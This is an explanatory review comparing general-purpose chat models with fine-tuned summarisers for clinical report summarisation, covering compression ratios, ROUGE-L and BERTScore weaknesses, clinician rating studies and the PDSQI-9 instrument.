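# Can general-purpose chat models summarise clinical reports safely, or do they only reword them? A comparison with fine-tuned summarisers

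## What counts as summarising a clinical report, and how is it measured?

Clinical summarisation means turning part of a patient's record into a shorter text that someone can act on. Doctors have long written these summaries themselves. A radiologist ends a report with a few lines on what the images mean, and a ward doctor writes up a hospital stay when the patient leaves. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, can draft the same documents in seconds, and hospitals now use general-purpose chat models to do this. Critics object that these models mostly reword the record, keeping nearly everything and failing to put the clinically important findings first, and that models with extra training on clinical summaries do better.

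How far the critics are right depends on what counts as a summary and how it is scored, and researchers have not settled either question. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024, only 16 of which stated who would read the summary.

### The texts and their readers

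The two main parts of a radiology report are the findings and the impression. The findings list everything the radiologist observed on the images, both normal and abnormal. The impression is a short closing section that states what matters and what it means, chiefly for the physician who ordered the scan. Much of the research concerns summarising the findings into an impression, and 17 of the 30 studies in the review used radiology reports. Half of the 30 used MIMIC, a public collection of records from a single Boston hospital. Bednarczyk and colleagues wonder whether clinical need or the availability of free data has determined what researchers study.

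The brief hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during a hospital stay. Its readers are those who take over the patient's care, such as a family doctor or an outpatient clinic. According to *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, the information they receive at discharge is often incomplete, late or unclear. Writing a hospital course requires combining many notes by different people, which makes it a different task from writing the conclusion of a one-page scan report. Only three of the 30 studies attempted to summarise hospital courses.

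The longitudinal record is the largest of all, containing everything that clinicians have written about a patient over the years. Its reader is typically a doctor who is meeting the patient for the first time and has a few minutes to prepare. One patient in five arrives at the hospital with a chart of about 206,000 words, roughly the length of *Moby-Dick*, according to earlier work on emergency visits and admissions cited in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025).

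*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) used six public datasets that pair clinical texts with summaries. The average lengths of the texts and summaries in five of them give an idea of how much shorter summaries are in existing practice. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the last column divides one average by the other.

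| Source text | Summary | Source tokens | Summary tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings (Open-i) | Impression | 52 | 14 | 0.27 |
| Chest X-ray findings (MIMIC-CXR) | Impression | 75 | 22 | 0.29 |
| CT and MRI findings (MIMIC-III) | Impression | 160 | 61 | 0.38 |
| Intensive-care progress note | List of problems | 1,013 | 23 | 0.02 |
| Conversation of doctor and patient | Assessment and plan | 1,512 | 211 | 0.14 |

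An impression is between a quarter and two-fifths as long as the findings, and a problem list is about a fiftieth as long as the note. The right amount of shortening varies, so anyone who claims that a model "does not condense" has to specify which text it was asked to shorten.

### The two kinds of model

A general-purpose chat model, such as ChatGPT, is a large language model trained for conversation and many other tasks, which a hospital uses without further training on clinical summaries. Users steer it through the prompt, the text they type in. In zero-shot prompting, the user asks for a summary without giving any worked examples, and in few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples before the request.

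A specialised summariser is a model of any size that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task, in this case pairs of clinical texts and their summaries. This training adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the internal numbers that determine its output. Many specialised summarisers are very small by current standards. BART-base, for example, has 139 million parameters, while even a small chat model has several billion.

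Two models in the study by Van Veen and colleagues are easy to misclassify. The GPT-4 that the paper's title calls "adapted" was given worked examples in its prompt, but its weights were not changed, so it counts as a general-purpose model. Med-Alpaca, a chat model with extra training on medical questions and answers, is not a specialised summariser either, because that training did not include summarising.

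### Rewording, shortening, selecting

A writer can do three separate things to a source text when summarising it. Rewording changes the phrasing but keeps the facts the same. Shortening reduces the number of words, and some of this can be done just by cutting filler and repetition. Selecting and interpreting means deciding which facts the reader needs, leaving out the rest, and stating what the remaining facts mean together. *Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings*, a scoping review, cites two more detailed schemes from theorists. One consists of selection, condensation and transformation, and the other, made for clinical work, has six steps that end in interpretation and synthesis.

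Computer scientists tend to use a different pair of terms. Extractive summarising copies sentences from the source, and abstractive summarising writes new ones. Abstractive summarising isn't necessarily more intelligent, because a model that paraphrases every sentence of the findings counts as abstractive even though it has selected nothing. The critics say chat models are abstractive in this shallow way.

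A real report helps here. Bhattacharya, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Abstractive Summarization Models for Clinical Radiology Reports*, print a chest X-ray report from MIMIC with its findings and impression. The findings take up 54 words in six sentences. They record:

- a single portable X-ray view;
- a tracheostomy tube, which lets the patient breathe through the neck;
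- no pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) and no pleural effusion (fluid in the same space);
- a hazy patch in the right upper lung, which may be consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) or an artefact of the image;
- a heart that looks large, perhaps only because of the angle of the view;
- intact bones.

The impression has 21 words and is 0.39 times as long as the findings. Only one of the six sentences in the findings, the one about the hazy patch, clearly carries over. The radiologist reworded it very little, since twelve of the impression's 21 words appear in that sentence in the same order. The impression omits the tube, the clear pleural space, the heart and the bones. Another radiologist might have kept the heart, because an enlarged heart can matter and the findings don't establish whether this one is enlarged.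 Content selection, the decision about which facts enter the summary, is a matter of judgement, and a single summary reflects only one clinician's judgement.

The impression also includes information missing from the findings. It describes the examination as a "limited study", which a reader could perhaps infer from the single portable view. It describes the hazy patch as extending from the upper lung to the middle of the lung. Instead of consolidation, which describes how the lung looks, it gives a possible cause, that the patch "may be infectious in etiology". This is the most useful part for the physician who ordered the scan, because infection can be treated.

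The radiologist could write this because they had the images and presumably knew why someone had ordered them. A model that receives only the findings has neither the images nor that reason. If it wrote "mid lung", that would be a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support, even though the clinician's own impression contains the same words. This complicates measurement, because researchers usually score a model's output against a reference summary written by a clinician, and a model that keeps to its source cannot reproduce all of this one.

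Two further errors concern which facts the summary includes. Over-inclusion means keeping true but clinically unimportant facts, for example by mentioning the intact bones in the impression. This wastes the reader's time and can make the important finding harder to notice. Omission means leaving out a fact the reader needed, such as the hazy patch.

### Measuring length

The simplest measure of condensing is the compression ratio, the length of the summary divided by the length of the source. A lower ratio means a more condensed text. In *Improving Radiology Report Conciseness and Structure via Local Large Language Models*, Hartsock, Araujo and colleagues (2024) call this ratio the Conciseness Percentage and calculate it from word counts. They had Mixtral, an open chat model that runs on a hospital's own computer, rewrite 814 CT reports to be more concise and better organised. They warn that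 the percentage does not show whether the words removed were clinically relevant.

Their own data support this warning. Mixtral sometimes omitted the findings for an organ, most often normal ones, and wrote "None" instead. When the researchers checked ten random reports per radiologist, they found this in three of ten with the best of their five prompting strategies and in six of ten with each of the others. Omitting findings shortens a report and so improves its compression ratio. However, 61 outputs were longer than the original report, often because Mixtral had repeated most of the findings as impressions.

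A ratio near 1 is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has not condensed the report, but a low ratio does not show whether it condensed the report well.

Some studies compare a model's output with the clinician's summary instead of the source, so an output that seems too long may still be shorter than the source. In MIMIC-CXR, for example, the findings average 75 tokens and the impression 22. A 44-token output would be twice as long as the average impression, and could fairly be called wordy, but it would be only 0.59 times as long as the average findings.

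### Measuring overlap with a reference

To assess content, most researchers use software to compare the output with the reference summary. Of the 30 studies that Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, 24 reported some version of ROUGE, a family of scores for shared words and word sequences. The version that matters most here is ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

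Suppose the reference has *m* words, the output has *n* words, and the longest common subsequence has *k* words. Then:

- recall = *k* / *m*, the share of the reference that turns up in the output;
- precision = *k* / *n*, the share of the output that turns up in the reference;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*k* / (*m* + *n*).

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and balances precision and recall. Because the denominator includes *n*, the number of words in the output, each extra word lowers the score unless it matches.

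Now take a reference of five words: "New small left pleural effusion". The table gives four possible outputs and their scores.

| Output | Words | Shared, in order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New small left pleural effusion. The heart size is normal. There is no pneumothorax. | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| New small right pleural effusion. | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
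| No new small left pleural effusion. | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Small left effusion has appeared since the prior study. | 9 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The first output is correct but over-inclusive, with two true but unimportant statements, and it scores 0.53. The second places the fluid on the wrong side of the chest, which could lead a clinician to insert a needle on that side, yet it scores 0.80. The third reports no new effusion and scores highest of the four. The last has the same meaning as the reference in different words and scores lowest.

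The extra statements should lower the score somewhat, since a radiologist would probably have left them out, but the penalty is disproportionate. If an output contains the whole reference, three extra words are enough to lower its score to 10/13 (0.77), below that of the output with the wrong side. Overlap scores of this type penalise length more heavily than a dangerous error, which puts wordy chat models at a disadvantage when they are compared with terse specialised ones.

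Measuring recall alone, as the summarisation contests of Lin's day did, removes the penalty. The first output then rises to 1.00, above the one with the wrong side, but so does the output that denies the effusion. A model could also include any amount of extra text without lowering its score. Van Veen and colleagues say the ROUGE-L in their study accounts for both precision and recall.

A text can score a ROUGE-L of about 0.3 without summarising anything, as the chest X-ray report shows. Copying out only the sentence about the hazy patch gives an F1 of 0.60 against the radiologist's impression. Copying the entire findings section still gives 0.32, about the same as the 0.33 that the best fine-tuned model in Bhattacharya and colleagues averaged over its test reports. Comparing one example with an average proves nothing about that model.

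### Does a measure of meaning do better?

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric meant to recognise similarity between texts that use different words. A language model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how the token functions in its sentence. Tokens with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. To calculate recall, the metric pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the output and averages the similarities. For precision, it does the same starting from the output, and F1 combines the two as before. The metric can therefore credit "consumers prefer imported cars" as a paraphrase of "people like foreign cars", although the two share only the word "cars".

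In practice, the scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest correcting for this by finding the average score *b* of randomly paired sentences and reporting (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.80, for example, raw scores of 0.88 and 0.82 become 0.40 and 0.10. Clinical papers often report the raw scores, which can make two very different systems look nearly equal.

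The deeper difficulty is that "left" and "right" are used in very similar ways, as are "present" and "absent". Several recent tests show how this affects scores. They concern reports that models write from images, but the scoring problem is the same because it also involves comparing one text with another. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, includes pairs of reports on the same scan, one correct and one wrong, whose BERTScores differ by 0.01 to 0.09. A reply that the scan allowed no answer scored about 0.81, roughly the same as fully correct reports. In the same set of examples, a correct two-word diagnosis got a ROUGE-L of zero.

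In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach, using hand-made rules to edit reference reports on spine MRI. Some edits were harmless, such as a standard header or a repeated sentence. Others reversed a negation or moved a finding to another vertebra. They conclude that the standard scores, including BERTScore, reflect clinical correctness poorly. A fluent report can score highly even though it puts a finding at the wrong vertebra. BERTScore thus has the same problem as ROUGE-L in the earlier example, although its designers meant it to measure meaning.

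In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested scores on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half of the pairs, the second report contained a clinically significant error, and in the other half it differed only in harmless ways. For each score, they looked for the cut-off that best separated the two groups. BERTScore sorted 24% of each group correctly and BLEU, an older relative of ROUGE, sorted 19%, while chance would give 50%. Results this far below chance mean that the scores ranked most of the harmless rewordings below most of the clinically significant errors, as one would expect if a rewording changes many words and an error changes one.

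Other groups have reached the same conclusion. *RadEval* (2025) finds that scores based on shared word sequences underrate reports whose clinical meaning is intact, and *RadMatch* (2026) adds that such scores miss factual errors. RadMatch is a newer type of method that splits each report into findings, marks how significant each one is, and uses a language model to judge whether the other report gets it right, gets it wrong or leaves it out. Language-model judges do better than word-sequence scores, but their performance is uneven. In the test by Lu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 91.5% of the significant errors and accepted 84% of the harmless variations. GPT-5.1 recognised 98.5% of the errors but also flagged more than half of the harmless variations as errors.

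All these methods depend on the reference summary being correct, and sometimes it is not. In one radiology example from Van Veen and colleagues, the clinician's summary confuses left and right and the model's does not, so scoring the model against that reference penalises it for a correct statement.

### Asking clinicians

The alternative is a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians rate summaries, usually without knowing who or what wrote them. Van Veen and colleagues had ten physicians compare model summaries with clinicians' summaries, 100 pairs for each of three tasks, on a five-point scale. Their three questions have become a common way to break quality down:

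- Completeness: which summary captures more of the important information?
- Correctness: which summary contains less false information?
- Conciseness: which summary contains less unimportant information?

Completeness thus concerns omissions, and correctness concerns hallucinations and other false statements. Conciseness concerns over-inclusion, not length as such, so a long summary full of important facts could be judged more concise than a shorter one. The answers only show which of two summaries is better, and both might be poor.

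The same researchers compared the physicians' judgements with the automatic scores and found correlations of about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These weak correlations matter because human evaluations are often missing or small. In the review by Bednarczyk and colleagues, ten of the 30 studies relied on automatic scores alone. The other twenty used human raters, but half of these studies had raters read 50 documents or fewer, and only four reported how well the raters agreed with one another.

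Agreement is worth knowing, because a rating that depends on who gives it says little about the summary. A standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When several doctors score summaries from 1 to 5, the observed disagreement is the average gap between two doctors' scores for the same summary. The expected disagreement is the average gap between two scores drawn at random from all the scores. Researchers usually square the gaps, so that a 1 against a 5 counts much more than a 4 against a 5. If the observed disagreement is 0.8 and the expected disagreement is 2.0, alpha is 1 − 0.8/2.0 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

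### An instrument made for machine summaries

The most careful attempt to standardise such ratings is the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9). A group from the University of Wisconsin and partners, including the records company Epic Systems, adapted it from an older questionnaire for notes written by doctors. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* sets out its nine attributes. A summary should be accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and synthesised, and it should cite its sources and avoid stigmatising language. Most items are scored from 1 to 5, with a description for nearly every score.

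Two of these items bear directly on the dispute over condensing. "Succinct" measures economy of language, with the lowest mark for a summary that is wordy and redundant throughout and the highest for one that puts every statement in the fewest possible words. It doesn't measure whether a statement belongs in the summary, so a terse list of thirty trivial facts could get full marks. Over-inclusion comes under "Useful", where the top mark requires every statement to be relevant to the intended reader and the level of detail to suit that reader.

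The rubric's "Synthesized" item comes closest to what the critics find missing. The rater first decides whether the notes contain anything to synthesize. The rubric's example is a patient who has a high reading on a long-term blood sugar test, has been prescribed metformin and admits to not following the diet. A summary could list these three facts, or it could say that the patient has poorly controlled diabetes because of trouble keeping to treatment. If synthesis was possible and the summary only lists the facts, it scores 3. A 5 requires reasoning across events and a clinical overview "with prioritized information".

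To test the PDSQI-9, its developers had GPT-4o and two smaller open models summarise three to five earlier notes for each of 200 patients. The notes had a median length of 2,971 words and the summaries 328.5, a ratio of about 0.11. Some prompts asked for errors so that the raters would see bad summaries as well as good ones. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, and the junior physicians took a median of eleven minutes for each. The time required helps explain why automatic scores persist, and why *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes attempts to have language models fill in the PDSQI-9 instead. Clinicians have also begun to use the instrument outside the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a September 2025 pilot in which a breast surgery team rated machine-written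 patient histories with a modified version.

The validation study reports an intraclass correlation of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575 for overall agreement between raters. The intraclass correlation describes the average of a whole panel's scores, in which raters' quirks partly cancel out, while alpha describes individual raters. Alpha is therefore more relevant to a hospital that plans to have one doctor check each summary. Even alpha may overstate agreement in everyday use, because the study's deliberately bad summaries widened the spread of scores, which makes agreement beyond chance easier to reach.

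Agreement also varied widely between attributes. Alpha was 0.66 for "Succinct", but only 0.35 for "Useful" and 0.31 for "Synthesized". Physicians can largely agree on whether a summary is wordy, but they agree much less on whether it contains the right information and makes sense of it, which is the part of the critics' charge that matters most for patients. On the preliminary question of whether the notes offered anything to synthesise, the raters were unanimous for 8.5% of 117 summaries.

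## Do general-purpose models condense clinical reports or reword them?

General-purpose models condense clinical reports in that their summaries are nearly always shorter than the source, but they also keep much that a clinician would leave out. In some published examples, a model shortened a report mainly by trimming the phrasing while keeping almost every fact, which is close to the rewording that critics describe. There is much less evidence for the more extreme complaint that the summaries are as long as the source.

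### Three impressions of the same scan

The most direct evidence comes from *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa, Florida. Four radiologists had each written 50 of the reports, including the first impression, during routine work. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, wrote the second. A specialised summariser wrote the third. Rad AI had fine-tuned it on two to five years of the same radiologists' past reports, excluding the 200 in the test. Both models received the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol.

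Ten clinicians rated the impressions without knowing their source. The four radiologists each rated their own 50 cases, at least six months after the last scan. Three other radiologists and three oncologists rated 80 cases each. All ten used scales from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

| | Radiologist | Tuned model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 41.2 | 34.2 | 75.1 |
| Average number of items | 2.9 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
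| Conciseness (original radiologists) | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
| Conciseness (independent radiologists) | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Completeness (original radiologists) | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Completeness (independent radiologists) | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness (original radiologists) | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Correctness (independent radiologists) | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Clarity (oncologists) | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
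| Clinical usefulness (oncologists) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |

GPT-4.1 used about 12 words per item (one line or bullet point), compared with 14 for the radiologists and 11 for the tuned model. Its items were similar in length to the others', but it wrote twice as many, so its summaries were longer mostly because they included more content.

Radiologists gave GPT-4.1's impressions an average conciseness score of 1.30, where 1 means excessive detail that obscures the key information. At least 70% of the scores must have been 1 to produce that average. The same radiologists found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly more complete than the others and about equally correct.

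Phadke and colleagues, who publish their prompt in full, used the word "concise" four times in it and asked GPT-4.1 for only the most important and relevant findings. They also had the model list the key findings, rank them by clinical significance and give reasons for including or excluding them before it wrote the impression. But they set no word limit and gave no sample impressions. They also told the model to use normal statements such as "no acute findings" where appropriate, which may have encouraged some of the extra items.

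All three groups of raters thought harm was unlikely from any type of impression. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), each group's average rating for the likelihood of harm was between 1.01 and 1.14 for every type. Average ratings for the extent of possible harm, from 1 (none) to 3 (severe harm or death), were between 1.05 and 1.21. The clearest difference was in the oncologists' ratings for extent, which favoured GPT-4.1 and averaged 1.05 for its impressions, 1.17 for the radiologists' and 1.18 for the tuned model's.

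The radiologists found the key information obscured yet saw almost no risk, which is a little odd. Perhaps they found the excess more irritating than dangerous. They also read without the time pressure of a clinic, a limitation that Phadke and colleagues acknowledge, and a hurried doctor is more likely to miss something on the fifth line of seven. The radiologists' judgements of risk are also only opinions, as the researchers did not follow any patients.

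The raters agreed poorly with one another. In each of two groups, 40 cases had a second rater. Among the independent radiologists, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for conciseness, but 0.30 for completeness and 0.03 for correctness. Among the oncologists, it was −0.09 for clinical usefulness, slightly worse than chance. For the harm ratings, it never exceeded 0.12 in either group. The low values are partly an artefact, because a few stray scores can pull alpha down to zero when almost all the others are the same. Still, conciseness showed the largest difference in the study and the best agreement between raters, while the small differences in completeness and harm are much less reliable.

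The paper comes from Rad AI, which sells the tuned model, and Moffitt. The same team wrote the prompt for GPT-4.1. The tuned model had also learned from the radiologists who later judged it, and they may have been able to tell the versions apart despite the blinding, because one of the three was about twice as long as the other two. These biases alone are unlikely to explain the gap in word counts, but Rad AI had no strong reason to look for a prompt that would close it.

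### What the extra items contain

Phadke and colleagues print one case with the impressions written by the radiologist, the tuned model and GPT-4.1. The patient had had a hilar cholangiocarcinoma, a cancer of the bile ducts where they leave the liver, and surgeons had removed the left part of the liver. The radiologist wrote in 15 words that the examination was stable, with no new or growing disease and stable changes from the surgery. The tuned model used 29 words, adding that the patient's small lung nodules were stable and that there were no new nodules or liver lesions. GPT-4.1 used 69 words in seven items, some of which combined several statements.

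| GPT-4.1's statement | Also in the radiologist's impression? | Also in the tuned model's? | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recurrence or progression of the cancer | Yes | Yes | Answer to the main question |
| Stable changes after liver surgery | Yes | Yes | Known and expected |
| Stable liver lesions, too small to characterise | No | No | Uncertain, unchanged |
| No new significant liver lesions | No | Yes | Normal, close to the main question |
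| Stable lung nodules, nothing new that looks suspicious | No | Yes | Uncertain, unchanged |
| No fluid around the lungs or heart | No | No | Normal |
| No enlarged lymph nodes | No | No | Normal |
| Stable calcifications in the left kidney, thickening around it | No | No | Incidental |
| No swelling of the kidney from blocked urine | No | No | Normal |
| No free air or fluid | No | No | Normal |
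| Mild diverticulosis (small pouches in the bowel wall) | No | No | Incidental |
| No destructive bone lesions | No | No | Normal |

The last seven rows, all normal or incidental, take up 34 of the 69 words. The kidney and bowel findings have no obvious connection to the cancer. Leaving out the lymph nodes and bones is more debatable, because cancer often spreads there and an oncologist may want them mentioned. But the first line, which reports no progressive disease, already covers them, because new cancer in the bones would count as progression. The radiologist evidently relied on that implication, whereas GPT-4.1 reported each organ separately.

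The difference was usually smaller than in this case. GPT-4.1's impression is 4.6 times as long as the radiologist's, but its impressions were only 1.8 times as long on average. The tuned model's impression is nearly twice as long as the radiologist's, although on average it wrote less than the radiologists did.

### The same habit elsewhere

Researchers with no such product to sell have seen the same thing. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Mayo Clinic and Mount Sinai, used reports on CT pulmonary angiography, a scan for blood clots in the arteries of the lungs. In one case, the radiologist used eight words to report no clot and no acute findings. GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote 35 words, adding that the right side of the heart worked normally, the lungs contained some old calcified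 spots, and the aorta and lymph nodes were normal.

In another case, the radiologist again wrote eight words, calling the chest negative. GPT-4o added a list of nine incidental findings, including two small hernias, a probable liver cyst and a 12 by 7 mm thyroid nodule. Most of the list is unnecessary for a doctor who wants to know about a clot. But a family doctor might well want to know about the thyroid nodule, so some findings that seem excessive next to a very short reference summary may be ones the radiologist should have included.

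A radiologist on the team also examined the 50 GPT-4o impressions with the lowest ROUGE-L scores and found wrong priorities or redundant detail in 37 of them. This doesn't show how common these faults are overall, because the lowest-scoring outputs tend to be the wordiest.

Bhattacharya and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 3,000 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC, a small number for this purpose, and compared them with GPT-4 on 500 others. They gave GPT-4 no examples and prompted it for one concise sentence on the key diagnostic and observational elements.

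| Model | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base, fine-tuned | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| PEGASUS-x-base, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

GPT-4 scores lower than all the fine-tuned models in the table on ROUGE-L but comes second on METEOR, a word-matching score that also credits synonyms and gives recall much more weight than precision. This is roughly what one would expect if its outputs contain most of what the radiologist wrote plus other things. The top five models have nearly the same BERTScore.

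The two test cases that Bhattacharya and colleagues print in full are more revealing than the scores. In the first, the findings take 61 words in six sentences to list a tracheostomy tube, a central line whose tip is hard to see, mild congestion of the blood vessels in the lungs, streaky patches at the base of the lungs that may be collapsed tissue or infection, and an unchanged outline of the heart. The radiologist's 20-word impression reports no significant change since the previous scan, then the congestion and the patches. GPT-4's 30-word impression opens with the tube and includes all five items.

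The second case is similar. GPT-4 shortened 64 words of findings to 34, while the radiologist wrote 22, and it again kept something from five of the six sentences. The radiologist used only two, about fluid in the lung tissue and patches at the lung bases, and added that the doctor should consider pneumonia. GPT-4 again began with the tracheostomy tube. Everything it wrote was correct, but the researchers call the tube and the unchanged outline of the heart peripheral.

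In these two cases, GPT-4 halved the length while dropping hardly any content. It cut verbs, articles and remarks about the patient's position, and joined short sentences into longer ones. It did very little selection, which fits the critics' description well. It also wrote three sentences in one case and two in the other, although the prompt allowed only one.

However, the researchers chose these cases, and there were only two. The specialised models did not always do better, either. In the second case, the fine-tuned PEGASUS produced 44 words, most of them copied from the findings, while BART left out the patches at the lung bases. When four master's students compared outputs for ten reports, they ranked GPT-4, T5 and BART first in three reports each and never ranked GPT-4 last. The students knew about language processing but not medicine, so their rankings are weak evidence of clinical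 value.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) used a different sort of record and helps to separate over-inclusion from length. Seven general practitioners in England invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and a practitioner who had not written the record each summarised it, with identical instructions to write about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three other practitioners then rated both summaries, giving 210 ratings for each type of summary.

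Raters agreed that the summary had no superfluous information in 91.9% of ratings of the clinicians' summaries, but in only 40.5% of ratings of GPT-4's. If both kept to the requested 100 words, GPT-4 must have used more words on things the raters thought unimportant, and a word limit alone would not fix that.

Even so, GPT-4 was less likely than the clinicians to omit something important, and more raters would have accepted its summaries for clinical use without edits. Overall, it scored 7.00 out of 10, against the clinicians' 7.39. The raters had also written the records and the competing summaries, and they correctly guessed whether a summary came from a person or a machine about nine times in ten. Some may have marked GPT-4 down because they recognised its style. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 percentage points on one question when the overall scores are so close.

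### Does the reader mind?

Radiologists write impressions for other doctors, and the two groups judge the extra detail differently. At Moffitt, every rater picked a favourite for each case. The published differences between the three versions imply the following totals.

| Raters | Radiologist's | Tuned model's | GPT-4.1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists (200 choices) | 105 | 87 | 8 |
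| Independent radiologists (240 choices) | 102 | 105 | 33 |
| Oncologists (240 choices) | 73 | 86 | 81 |

The oncologists' choices split almost evenly three ways. They found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer, but no more useful. Phadke and colleagues suggest that readers outside radiology may benefit from more context. About half of the optional comments explaining a choice were about the level of detail, so raters evidently noticed the difference.

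An early study had already found a similar split. Sun, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports*, gave GPT-4 the findings of 50 chest X-rays and asked for a one-line impression. Three radiologists rated the human impressions as more coherent, comprehensive and factually consistent than GPT-4's, and less harmful. Two referring physicians thought GPT-4's were more coherent and less harmful. The radiologists' complaints differed from those at Moffitt. They objected to unsupported statements, false certainty and missing information, problems perhaps caused by the one-line limit.

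The two studies together rely on the judgement of only five doctors who were not radiologists, too few to show that readers in general are content with long impressions. The practitioners in the simulated records study, who were the intended readers of those summaries, objected to superfluous information. An oncologist reading one scan for a patient they know may tolerate more detail than a family doctor catching up on ten consultations.

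### Are the summaries as long as the source?

Testing this claim requires the lengths of both the findings and the impression, but most studies give only one. Phadke and colleagues report only the length of the impressions, which still allows a rough check. GPT-4.1's impressions were 1.8 times as long as the radiologists', so its compression ratio (impression length divided by findings length) was also about 1.8 times theirs. GPT-4.1's ratio would be 1 only if the findings were just 75 words long, which would make the radiologists' ratio 0.55. Radiologists in the MIMIC-III set of CT and MRI reports averaged 0.38. If the Moffitt radiologists had the same ratio, GPT-4.1's was about 0.7. It would be lower still if the Moffitt findings were longer, as they may well be for cancer scans that cover the chest to the pelvis.

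Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues (2025) provide the best support for the claim that general-purpose models only reword reports, in *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*. They used discharge notes of heart patients from MIMIC-III. When they simply asked GPT-4o to summarise a trial note, the summary was longer than the note. They then changed the prompt to ask for a "short structured summary" and ran it on 15 other notes, which averaged 320 words. These summaries were on average only 23% shorter than the notes (a compression ratio of 0.77), and two were longer, by 10% and 6%.

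These results are poor for anyone who wants a condensed text, but the task explains some of them. A discharge note is already a summary of a hospital stay. The researchers wanted an intermediate version to turn into plain language for patients later, so they valued keeping nearly everything. They counted 37 important items of information in one 128-word note. They also asked for structure, and headings add words without adding facts. The summaries had about 34 headings and bullet points each.

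Longer notes also shrank more. The five notes under 200 words shrank by 11% on average, and the four over 400 words by 37%. Other studies fit the same trend. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, emergency doctors' notes averaged 802.5 words, while the median summary length was 235 words for GPT-4 and 369.5 for the older GPT-3.5. The table compares these with the two chest X-rays and the multi-note records from the PDSQI-9 validation. The ratios are approximate because some divide a median by an average.

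| Source text | Model | Source words | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings, two cases (Bhattacharya and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 61 and 64 | 0.49 and 0.53 |
| Discharge notes (Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 320 | 0.77 |
| Emergency notes | GPT-3.5 | 802.5 | 0.46 |
| Emergency notes | GPT-4 | 802.5 | 0.29 |
| Three to five notes per patient (PDSQI-9) | GPT-4o and two open models | 2,971 | 0.11 |

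None of the averages is close to 1. Mixtral also lengthened only about 7% of the CT reports in the study by Hartsock and colleagues.

Much larger ratios appear in the literature for a different task, explaining reports to patients. In *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, Proff, Salam and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose models 60 invented German reports averaging 56 words. The outputs averaged 244 words for Llama 3, 269 for GPT-4o and 275 for Mixtral, more than four times the length of the originals. These lengths are weak evidence of a failure to condense, because the researchers had asked for explanations in five fixed parts that patients could understand, with every medical term explained at first mention. The models also received only the reason for the scan and the impression, which is already a radiologist's summary.

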